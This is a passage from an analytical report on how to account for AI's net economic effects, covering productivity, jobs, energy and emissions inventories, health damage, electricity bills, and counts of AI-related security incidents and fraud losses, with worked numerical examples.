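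In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels compared industries more formally. They found that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. Researchers have to make assumptions like this because the US national accounts have no separate line for AI.

The best evidence would come from following individual firms for several years, recording when each began using AI seriously and its output, prices and hours before and after. Brynjolfsson would have a strong case if early users became more productive than other firms only after they adopted AI. If productivity growth had risen just as much at firms that barely use AI, the Federal Reserve economists would have the better explanation. The data would have to include firms that lost customers or closed, since otherwise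 business won from rivals would look like a national gain.

### Data centres and the productivity J-curve

GDP includes spending on a data centre as investment during construction. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports, and GDP rises by $4 billion, even if nobody ever uses the building. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, although computer imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

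The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* argues that this spending, rather than the use of AI, could be driving the growth he cites. (It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.) The objection is stronger for GDP than for output per hour. Building data centres adds hours worked as well as output, so it raises productivity only if an hour of construction produces more than an average hour elsewhere.

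In a net account, the domestic labour and materials used to build a data centre are a cost, because they could have been used to make something else. The payment for the chips is also a cost. The benefit comes later, from the services the data centre provides. Adding the rise in GDP during construction to the value of those services would count a cost as a benefit.

By contrast, the reorganisation behind the productivity J-curve makes productivity look worse than it is. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units of output a year. For one year, five of them stop their normal work to clean up data, redesign procedures and train the others. Measured output falls to 95. The five have made something of lasting value, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. The next year everyone returns to normal work, and the firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, although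 it is only 10% above where it started. The dip and the rise form a J when plotted over time.

Syverson and Brynjolfsson developed this idea with Daniel Rock. Brynjolfsson now believes that the United States is moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase", while Syverson is more cautious. One sign in Brynjolfsson's favour comes from finance executives, whose revenue and staffing forecasts imply a 1.8% gain in output per worker for 2026. That is close to the gain they reported for 2025, as a lag of about a year would predict. But the same executives made the forecasts, and they may simply be optimistic.

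The size of the gain that the J-curve could be hiding depends on how much firms are investing in ways that statisticians don't count. Direct spending is too small to hide much. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357. Staff time could matter far more. To hide a 2% gain, everyone would have to spend about 2% of their working time, or 48 minutes a week, on learning and reorganising, which is quite possible.

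### What a lost job costs

When a worker loses a $50,000 job, most of that sum is a transfer rather than a net loss. Suppose an AI system that costs $5,000 a year takes over all the work of a clerk who earned $50,000. She is unemployed for six months, receives $10,000 in benefits, and then finds a job at $40,000 a year. For simplicity, her new employer pays her exactly what her work is worth, and there are no taxes on wages.

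| First year, in dollars | Old employer | Clerk | Taxpayers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wage | +50,000 | −50,000 | – | 0 |
| AI system | −5,000 | – | – | −5,000 |
| Unemployment benefit | – | +10,000 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Six months in the new job | – | +20,000 | – | +20,000 |
| **Total** | **+45,000** | **−20,000** | **−10,000** | **+15,000** |

The clerk's old wage cancels out because her employer saves what she loses. The AI now does her old work, so society keeps that output and gains whatever she produces next, minus the cost of the AI. Her six months of unemployment cost $20,000, the value of what she would have produced by starting the new job at once. Her old skills may be worthless in the new job, but its lower salary already reflects this, so a separate entry for lost skills would count the same loss twice.

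Ill health and distress have no matching gain for anyone else, so the account must subtract them in full. If they do the clerk more than $15,000 of harm, the first year ends in a net loss. (Any enjoyment she gets from the free time goes on the other side, though people who are looking for work may get little.)

The employer's incentives are also wrong. The employer profits from replacing the clerk with any system that costs less than $50,000 a year. Society gains in the first year only if the system costs less than $20,000, and in later years only if it costs less than $40,000, the value of the work she now does elsewhere. A $45,000 system would therefore save the employer money but leave society as a whole worse off.

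Income can shift from workers to owners even when society as a whole gains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Widespread replacement of clerks by AI would produce such a fall, but other causes could too.

### How many jobs, compared with what?

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, equivalent to 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The baseline is the same firms without AI, so the figure leaves out jobs at new firms and jobs created because higher productivity makes people richer. Employees surveyed in the United States instead expect AI to raise employment at their workplaces by 0.5%. Baslandze and colleagues, using a similar baseline, calculate that AI will reduce American employment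 by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%.

Many of these jobs will disappear without anyone being dismissed. British executives expect about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. The harm then falls on applicants who would have got the jobs, and its size depends on how much worse off each of them is doing something else.

The American economy added 1.46 million jobs in 2024 and only 181,000 in 2025. Blaming AI for the whole difference would assume that nothing else changed. American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect, a 0.09% reduction in employment over three years, which would be roughly 140,000 jobs nationwide.

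A study by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues uses workers less exposed to AI as the baseline. In payroll data from the company ADP, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Fortune (2026) reports that the effect kept growing by about half a percentage point a month up to April 2026. The pattern remains when the researchers leave out the whole technology industry, which weakens the common objection that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back.

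Reviewers disagree about how much weight this deserves. In a review of recent research, Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. SIEPR, a Stanford institute, concludes in *What is really happening to jobs?* that the overall effect on employment is likely to be small, but that AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on people early in their careers. The pattern has lasted and holds up under the obvious checks, so AI is probably doing some harm to young people's prospects in these occupations.

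The 16% is still not a count of lost jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and eight move from exposed occupations to the others. Exposed occupations now employ 92 people and the others 108, so employment in exposed occupations has fallen 15% relative to the others, though everyone still has a job. If the eight had become unemployed instead, the figures would be 92 and 100. The relative fall would be only 8%, but the harm would be much greater.

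## Inventories of energy, carbon, water and air pollution

Part of AI's external damage is environmental, from the electricity and water that data centres use. Researchers usually estimate this part in two steps, adding up physical quantities such as kilowatt-hours, tonnes and litres and then putting a price on each. For the carbon emissions of one AI service, the first step is

Emissions = (energy per query × number of queries + energy for training) × emissions per unit of electricity + emissions from making the hardware

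Published footprints differ largely because analysts set different system boundaries, meaning that they include different activities in their inventories. An estimate of energy per query, for example, may or may not include cooling and the machines kept idle in case demand rises.

### One prompt, five footprints

The best-documented figure for a chatbot's energy use comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips in the most efficient data centres lowers the figure to 0.10 Wh.

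The carbon figure varies more. Google buys a lot of clean power, and its electricity works out to 94 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilowatt-hour with credit for those purchases and 345 grams without it.

| What the footprint includes | Energy | CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the most efficient data centres | 0.10 Wh | 0.009 g |
| All serving machines, idle capacity and cooling | 0.24 Wh | 0.023 g |
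| The same, plus making the hardware | 0.24 Wh | 0.033 g |
| The same, without credit for clean power | 0.24 Wh | 0.093 g |
| The same, plus a share of training | – | 0.14–0.21 g |

For the same prompt, the widest boundary gives more than twenty times the emissions of the narrowest. The last row is the least certain because Elsworth and colleagues did not measure training. The row instead uses a range from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), an accounting framework from the company Watershed, in which training made up 32% to 56% of a hypothetical business customer's footprint.

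That range is wide because developers don't disclose how much use each model gets before they retire it. Meta estimated that training Llama 3.3 70B emitted 11,390 tonnes. That adds 0.11 grams to each answer if the model gives 100 billion answers, or 0.011 grams if it gives a trillion. Once a model exists, its training emissions can't be undone, just as the training money in the chatbot example can't be recovered.

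Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would underestimate total energy use, because the figure is a median and a few prompts use far more. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the hundredth uses 150 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh but the average is 1.7 Wh. The figure is also old, which matters because Google had cut the energy use of its median prompt 33-fold in the year before the measurement.

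Estimates of water use also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.26 millilitres per prompt, or about five drops, but this counts only water used at the data centre, not at the power stations that supply its electricity. They cite other estimates of 10 to 50 millilitres per answer, including 45 from a life-cycle assessment by the French developer Mistral. Even an agreed volume would be hard to price, because a litre that evaporates in a rainy region does much less harm than one taken from a town short of water.

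### From prompts to agents

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to a common boundary that includes the server and cooling but not idle machines, training or manufacturing. Estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the five that describe standard commercial systems were between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Many of the high figures come from tests that don't resemble commercial use, such as those where chips handle one request at a time. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* finds that estimates from such tests overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times.

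So the energy cost of a chat answer is fairly well known, but agents use far more, as Bahi's central estimates show.

| Task | Energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 |
| One task handed to an agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 |

The energy figure for an agent's task comes from one user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used roughly 170 kilowatt-hours. About 96% of the text processed was earlier material that the agent reread at each step, and only about 0.4% was the model's output.

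Estimates of the energy needed for that rereading are mostly guesswork, because Anthropic publishes no energy figures for Claude. Hausfather assumes that rereading takes 10% as much energy as reading new text, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it. Price is weak evidence of energy use, since companies also set prices to win customers. When Hausfather varies the 10% figure from 1% to 25% and tries other methods, the totals range from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours.

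Direct measurements of the energy AI agents use are starting to appear. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a server's energy use while an agent based on a small open model fixed software bugs. Readings from the graphics chips alone missed about 44% of the energy. An inventory based on chip readings would therefore need to multiply them by about 1.8 for this kind of work, before adding the energy used for cooling.

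### How much of the total is AI?

National and global inventories start with the servers that companies have installed and the power those servers draw. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used totals. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

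Most data-centre electricity does not yet go to AI. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, reports the IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, just under a third of the total. The rest goes to streaming, banking, messaging and everything else online, so attributing the total to AI would roughly triple its estimated electricity use. The division is rough because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

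Adding up chatbot queries gives a far lower total. Ritchie assumes people send 10 billion queries a day and that each uses 1 Wh, a high estimate for a text query. The total is 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the electricity that AI-focused centres use. Training explains little of the rest, since even some of the largest reported training runs used less than 1 TWh. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people hardly notice, in search results, social media feeds, advertising and business software.

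A net account must use the same boundary for benefits as for costs. If it compared the $172 billion that American users gain from generative AI with the electricity used by every AI data centre, it would attribute electricity used for ranking advertisements to generative AI. If it counted only the electricity used for chat queries, it would leave out the electricity used by coding agents, which some of the same users value.

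Agents could quickly raise total electricity use. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for twenty short answers and gave an agent ten tasks every day, these requests would use about as much electricity as one forecast gives for all data centres in 2026. This is not a prediction, since the energy per task may fall as fast as Google's did.

Ritchie puts AI's share of the world's energy below 0.2% in 2025, while Kolasi and Damiani (2026), in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, attribute about 1.1% of the world's energy demand and 1.2% of its greenhouse gas emissions to AI in 2026. One year's growth can't explain a gap that large, so the two estimates must assign very different activities or amounts of energy to AI.

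### Average and marginal emissions

The next step is to convert electricity use into emissions. An average rate is a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it generates. A net account instead needs the marginal rate, which is how much emissions change for each unit change in demand.

Suppose a grid gets 50 TWh a year from nuclear plants and wind farms and 50 TWh from gas, which emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. New data centres then need another 10 TWh.

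| How the grid meets the new demand | Actual rise in emissions |
|---|---|
| Existing gas plants run for longer | 4 million tonnes |
| The data centres pay for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built | Close to zero |
| The data centres buy the output of an existing nuclear plant, and gas replaces it for everyone else | 4 million tonnes |

In the first case, the average method assigns the data centres only 2.2 million tonnes, because it counts a share of the old nuclear and wind power as theirs. In the third, a "market-based" account, which credits companies for the clean power they buy, shows zero emissions even though total emissions have risen by 4 million tonnes. Google's 94 grams is a market-based figure. Whether it understates the effect of a prompt depends on how many of the clean plants exist because Google paid for them.

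Data centres run for many years, so the most suitable rate in principle is the long-run marginal rate, which reflects the power plants that companies build or keep open to meet lasting demand. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that analysts rarely use this rate and dispute how to calculate it. The calculation requires a forecast of what companies would have built without the data centres, and the answer differs by region.

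### From tonnes to dollars

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists model how much the extra tonne warms the planet and how much that warming harms health, harvests and property, then convert the future harm into a value today. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) uses two figures from the Biden administration, about $50 a tonne from 2021 and about $190 from 2023.

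Discounting alone can produce a gap of that size, because a tonne emitted today does harm for centuries. Suppose it causes $4 of damage every year for 200 years. The present value of that damage is $196 at a discount rate of 2%, $133 at 3% and $57 at 7%. Estimates also differ because economists disagree about how much harm severe warming would do. A government that counts only harm to its own residents will get a much lower figure than one that counts harm to everybody.

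AI could change this calculation by speeding up economic growth, which raises the discount rate. With Freeman and Groom's formula, a permanent rise in growth from 1.5% to 5% a year would cut today's value of the same $4 a year from $208 to $64. But a richer world would have more property for storms to destroy, so the yearly damage would probably rise above $4.

Applied to AI, the choice of price changes the total by billions of dollars. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports the IEA's estimate that generating electricity for data centres emits 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year. At the same rate per unit of electricity, the AI-focused centres of 2025 emitted about 67 million tonnes. The damage is $3.4 billion at $50 a tonne and $12.8 billion at $190. (The IMF's comparison of AI's extra carbon with its extra growth depends on the same choice.)

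A single user does little damage. A million Gemini prompts do about $40 of harm, using the widest footprint in the first table and the higher carbon price. Agents do more harm, but they also cost more to run. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a project in which Claude rewrote a medical software package in seven programming languages. The main session used an estimated 70 kilowatt-hours and $439 worth of computing at list prices. At the average American emission rate and $190 a tonne, the carbon damage is about $4.50, or 1% of that price. Even if the energy estimate is five times too low, the carbon damage would be too small to determine whether such a project was worthwhile.

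### Damage to health

Power stations also emit fine particles and gases that cause heart and lung disease. To estimate the harm, researchers model how the wind spreads the pollution, how many people breathe it and how many more of them die. They then multiply the deaths by the value of a statistical life, the figure agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimate that American data centres caused $6.7 billion of harm to health in 2023, including about 430 deaths. They project between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion for 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows. The higher figure includes about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Muller estimates that the electricity data centres used in 2025 caused $24.6 billion of damage, but only $4.6 billion of that is from air pollution and the other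 $20 billion is climate damage.

Muller's air pollution figure is lower than Han and colleagues', although the data centres he covers use 42% more electricity. Han and colleagues put the cost of power-station pollution at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Muller puts it at 1.8 cents. He counts only deaths, to avoid counting the same illness twice, while they add asthma and other conditions. The two studies also use different pollution models. Muller takes most of his emissions from 2025 records, whereas Han and colleagues use government projections based on the rules in force in May 2018. They acknowledge that this may make their estimates substantially uncertain. Muller's figure is the better guide to recent damage from power stations.

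Both studies use average emissions, so neither directly measures what would change if the data centres closed. They understate the harm where new demand keeps an old coal plant open and overstate it where the demand leads to new solar farms. Han and colleagues report that coal plants are already being kept open in some regions. Grid averages also miss data centres' own power plants. The researcher Michael Cork, interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, found that pollution from on-site fossil-fuel plants could seriously affect health. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

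Both headline figures cover more than AI. Han and colleagues first called their paper *The Unpaid Toll: Quantifying the Public Health Impact of AI*, and Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI* presented its estimate of 1,300 deaths as a toll of AI. The paper's current version more accurately describes the same kind of estimate as the impact of data centres. Muller's total includes cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the damage. He assumes that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' electricity, which puts its share of the damage at $3.7 billion. That looks too low for 2025. Ritchie's figures suggest that AI-focused centres used about 40% of American data centres' electricity, which would raise AI's share of the damage to nearly $10 billion.

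The location of the damage matters as well as the total. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres across the border in Virginia. Han and colleagues tested what would happen if a large technology company moved computing work between its 13 American sites to reduce harm to health. Modelled health damage fell by about a quarter, while electricity costs and carbon emissions fell slightly. The test assumed that each site could use up to 50% more power than usual, which may be optimistic, but moving work between sites is a decision that a company could make.

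### A writer's carbon footprint

An inventory can measure AI accurately and still mislead if the baseline is wrong. In 2024, Bill Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that AI emits far less carbon than a human writer does when writing. They counted a share of a person's whole carbon footprint, including food, heating and travel, as emissions from writing. But the writer still eats and heats the house when AI does the writing, so using AI doesn't avoid those emissions.

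Hausfather puts the average American's footprint at about 18 tons a year, or roughly 2 kilograms an hour. A short chat answer emits about 0.12 grams on the average American grid. If a page takes an hour to write, mistakenly attributing all of that hour's emissions to the writing makes the human appear to emit some 17,000 times as much as the chatbot.

Having AI write the page changes emissions by much less. A laptop draws about 50 watts, so an hour of writing emits 17 grams. If the writer shuts the laptop for that hour, the chatbot saves nearly all of that. If the writer keeps using the laptop for something else, the chatbot saves nothing and adds 0.12 grams. A 150 Wh agent task emits about 51 grams, more than the hour on the laptop, so using an agent raises emissions whether or not the writer shuts the laptop. The extra page or free hour may well be worth the added emissions, but the account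 should list that benefit separately from carbon.

### Savings that have not happened yet

AI can also cut emissions, for example by adjusting a building's heating or helping a grid absorb wind power. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. People who conclude that AI saves more energy than it uses, however, are comparing potential savings with actual consumption.

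The IEA attaches the condition that the world overcomes the barriers to wider use of AI. Its survey of energy companies found that the biggest barrier is a lack of digital skills. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts the energy sector's slow adoption of AI with the technology's rising demand for power.

A net account should include only the savings that people achieve and would not have achieved without AI. Suppose companies achieve a quarter of the potential saving of 13 exajoules, and ordinary thermostats and control software would have delivered half of that quarter anyway. The saving due to AI is then 1.6 exajoules, less than half of what data centres are likely to use in 2030. Both shares are invented, but anyone who claims the full 13 exajoules is assuming that companies achieve the entire potential saving and that none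 of it would have happened without AI.

The account should include AI's side effects on energy demand. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the whole 3% saving. The account should also count the benefits of that growth. AI can make oil and gas cheaper to find and extract, and cheaper fuel encourages people to burn more.

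Even savings that companies do achieve can't justify every use of AI. A program that cuts a factory's fuel use is worth having whether or not anyone uses AI to generate videos, and it doesn't make generating them any less polluting.

### What a higher electricity bill pays for

Data centres can push household electricity bills up or down. According to the IEA, prices tend to rise where supply is tight and new demand requires new plants and lines. They can fall where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) plots changes in demand against changes in prices between 2019 and 2024, and finds that growing demand did not necessarily bring higher prices. This is weak evidence that data centres don't raise prices, since their owners look for places with plentiful, cheap power, where prices might have fallen further without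 the data centres.

When bills do rise, part of the increase is usually a transfer, as in the AEP Ohio example. If a region's households use 10 TWh a year and new data centres raise the price by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the households pay $100 million more a year for the same amount of electricity.

| $ million a year | Households | Owners of existing plants | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price for power that costs no more to generate | −70 | +70 | 0 |
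| Households' share of new lines and plants | −30 | – | −30 |
| **Total** | **−100** | **+70** | **−30** |

Only the $30 million is a resource cost. It counts as a cost of the data centres even though households pay it, because nobody would have built the lines without the data centres. The data centres' own payments for new equipment also count.

If households respond to the higher price by using less power, they also lose some comfort. The comfort lost by cutting 0.2 TWh would be worth about $1 million more than the money they save, since households give up the least valuable uses first.

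A fall in household bills can also be mainly a transfer of costs. If a data centre takes over $20 million of a grid's fixed costs, households pay $20 million less, but the grid costs as much as before.

Households fare worst when a utility builds a power line that nobody needs. The IEA warns that data centres often ask for larger grid connections than they use at first, and that some planned projects don't go ahead. If a utility spends $200 million on a connection for a data centre that never opens, its customers may pay for steel and labour that produced nothing. An account that covers only working data centres would leave out that loss.

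## Counts of security incidents and fraud losses

An inventory of AI-enabled fraud and hacking has to start from reports, whereas an energy inventory can start from meter readings. A report exists only if somebody notices a harm, connects it with AI and writes it down. Totals can therefore rise because victims, journalists or editors report more incidents, even if criminals' behavior hasn't changed.

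### What the incident trackers count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, lists "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Human editors decide which submissions qualify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, counts 362 incidents in this database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

The database has grown faster in 2026. Atherton (2026) counted 109 new entries from February to April in *AI Incident Roundup*, and another 148 from May to July. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, which implies about 210 more. New entries therefore rose from 36 a month to about 60.

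These figures count entries by the date editors added them, which can be years after the harm happened. One entry added in November concerns a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software. The ring started in 2022, and prosecutors indicted its members in September 2026. Because editors keep adding old cases, the totals for past years also change.

The ring allegedly took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people, but it counts as one incident, the same as a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka without hurting anyone. A count that gives both the same weight can't measure damage.

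The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has much higher counts because software collects its entries from news in many languages. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026, roughly 1,300 more than an OECD total from mid-September. A hazard is an event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The software classed six of 16 consecutive entries from 9 and 10 November as hazards, including a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. It classed the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident, although some of that harm is a transfer, as in the clerk example.

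Other trackers may not be independent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database. Its charts can show patterns in those reports, but they don't confirm the total number of incidents.

Part of the rise in these counts must come from wider use of AI. The AI Incident Database's total grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025, so if AI use grew by more than that, the number of incidents per use fell. That rate is what matters to someone deciding whether to use an AI system, but a net account has to use the total. In a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in each year, but the share of those with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Heavier use at the same firms might explain that rise.

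News coverage also affects the count. The OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news. Harm could still have grown, since there is far more AI news than before, but the falling share is a reason not to treat the rising count as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

### Fraud complaints that mention AI

Crime reports do record financial losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints of internet crime, with total losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it includes an "AI Related" label, which covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses.

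| Crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
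| **All internet crime** | **$20,877 million** | **$893 million** | **4.3%** |

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about shares in a fictitious AI company would qualify even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand. The label also misses some cases because, as the FBI points out, victims often can't tell that AI wrote the messages they received. And since the label is new, its count could rise in 2026 only because more victims think to mention AI.

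The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A global account would treat the stolen money as a transfer from victims to criminals, but it would also count the harm to the trafficked people, which no loss figure includes.

The row for ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, has the opposite fault. The $32 million excludes lost business, staff time, wages, files and equipment, which are the resource costs that matter most in a net account. Some victims also report no amount.

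### How much of the loss AI causes

Even a complete record of crimes involving AI would not show how much crime AI caused, because some victims would have lost their money anyway. The attributable fraction is the share of losses that would not have happened without AI. Epidemiologists use the same measure to estimate how much disease smoking causes.

Suppose AI is used in 40% of fraud losses and makes an attempted fraud 25% more likely to succeed. Out of 1,000 losses, 400 involve AI. Without AI, the same attempts would have produced 400 ÷ 1.25 = 320 losses, so AI caused 80 of the 1,000, an attributable fraction of 8%.

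AI can also let a criminal make more attempts. A fraudster who sends three times as many messages, each a quarter more likely to work, causes 3.75 times as many losses. The calculation should then use this combined multiple.

| Losses from AI users, compared with the same criminals without AI | Share of all losses that AI causes |
|---|---|
| The same | 0% |
| 1.25 times as many | 8% |
| Twice as many | 20% |
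| 3.75 times as many | 29% |
| They would have caused none | 40% |

The 40% figure is an upper limit, correct only if every loss that involved AI would have been avoided without it. The lower rows may still overstate the harm if some victims would have fallen for a different scam instead.

With the 1.25 multiple, AI caused about $179 million of the $893 million in losses from complaints that mention it. But if AI featured in 40% of all reported losses, the same multiple implies that it caused $1.7 billion. The damage from AI could therefore be either below or above $893 million.

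The average reported loss is about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI, almost double the $20,700 average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI and only 7% of the rest.

In investment fraud, the average loss is $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $117,000 for those that don't, a difference of 24%. If AI caused all of that difference and brought in no extra victims, it added $123 million to investment losses. This estimate is unreliable because people who lost more may write longer complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI. In romance and technical-support fraud, complaints that mention AI involve smaller losses than average.

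### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to AI. Its summary states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", the most widely mocked figure in this field. "Drives" implies that AI caused the attacks, but the figure doesn't even establish that AI was involved. Two of the four researchers were at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

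The figure of 2,272 equals the number of attacks by eight criminal groups that the paper lists as users of AI. LockBit accounts for 815 of them. The paper counts every attack by a listed group as an AI attack, whether or not the group used AI in it. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites an article with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, but 2025 is after the period studied. FunkSec, which the security company Check Point described as powered by AI, carried out 74 attacks, or 2.6% of all those studied.

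MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine reports that the school promised a revised version. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, argued that companies that investigate attacks keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

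Beaumont's evidence is much better than the paper's, because investigators look at individual attacks. It still doesn't quite rule out a role for AI, since a criminal could have used an AI-written message to steal the password. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2025 mention AI, but a company whose files are locked has little way of knowing how the attackers prepared.

Even if 81% of attacks used AI, that would not mean AI caused 81% of attacks. If AI made each attack a quarter more likely to succeed, 16% of attacks would be attributable to it. If also only half of the listed groups' attacks used AI, the share would be 8%, or about 225 attacks instead of 2,272.

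An accurate percentage can mislead in the same way. *Trust under Pressure* (Kaiser and Steinorth, 2026), a presentation for banks, describes an espionage operation disclosed in November 2025 in which an AI agent did 80–90% of the work, against about 30 targets. This percentage is AI's share of the work. Finding its share of the harm would require an estimate of how many of those targets the same spies would have broken into without AI.

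### Why $40 billion and $893 million differ

Deloitte, a consultancy, predicts that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion in 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2027 forecast is about 45 times the losses in 2025 reports that mentioned AI, a gap too large for two years of growth to explain.

The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Deloitte's starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion of losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2023. Kaiser and Steinorth, who work for Deloitte in Germany, show the same series under the heading "GenAI-enabled fraud losses", with $21 billion for 2025. Total reported losses that year were $20.9 billion. The series therefore appears to track nearly all internet crime, including frauds that did not involve AI.

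The $893 million is too low because some victims don't report the crime or don't realise that AI was used. But unreported crime can't explain the gap, because Deloitte's series seems to start from the same complaints.

The forecast rests on judgement. Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud on how much generative AI might help, then assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. In the aggressive scenario, losses from AI-enabled email fraud reach $11.5 billion in 2027. Reported losses from business email compromise, with or without AI, were $2.7 billion in 2022 and rose only to $3.0 billion by 2025.

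To estimate how much AI adds to fraud losses, Deloitte would also need a forecast of losses without AI. Reported losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, so rapid growth alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. If losses without AI grew by 20% a year from 2023, they would reach $25.5 billion in 2027, and AI would account for $14.5 billion of the $40 billion. If they grew by 30% a year, AI would account for about $5 billion.

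### Autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

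The counterfactual is what the same people would have done with older tools. AI can lead to additional attacks even when the attacks aren't novel. Suppose a break-in has a 5% chance of yielding $10,000, for an average of $500. Nobody would attempt it for profit if it cost $1,000, but many would if AI cut the cost to $100.

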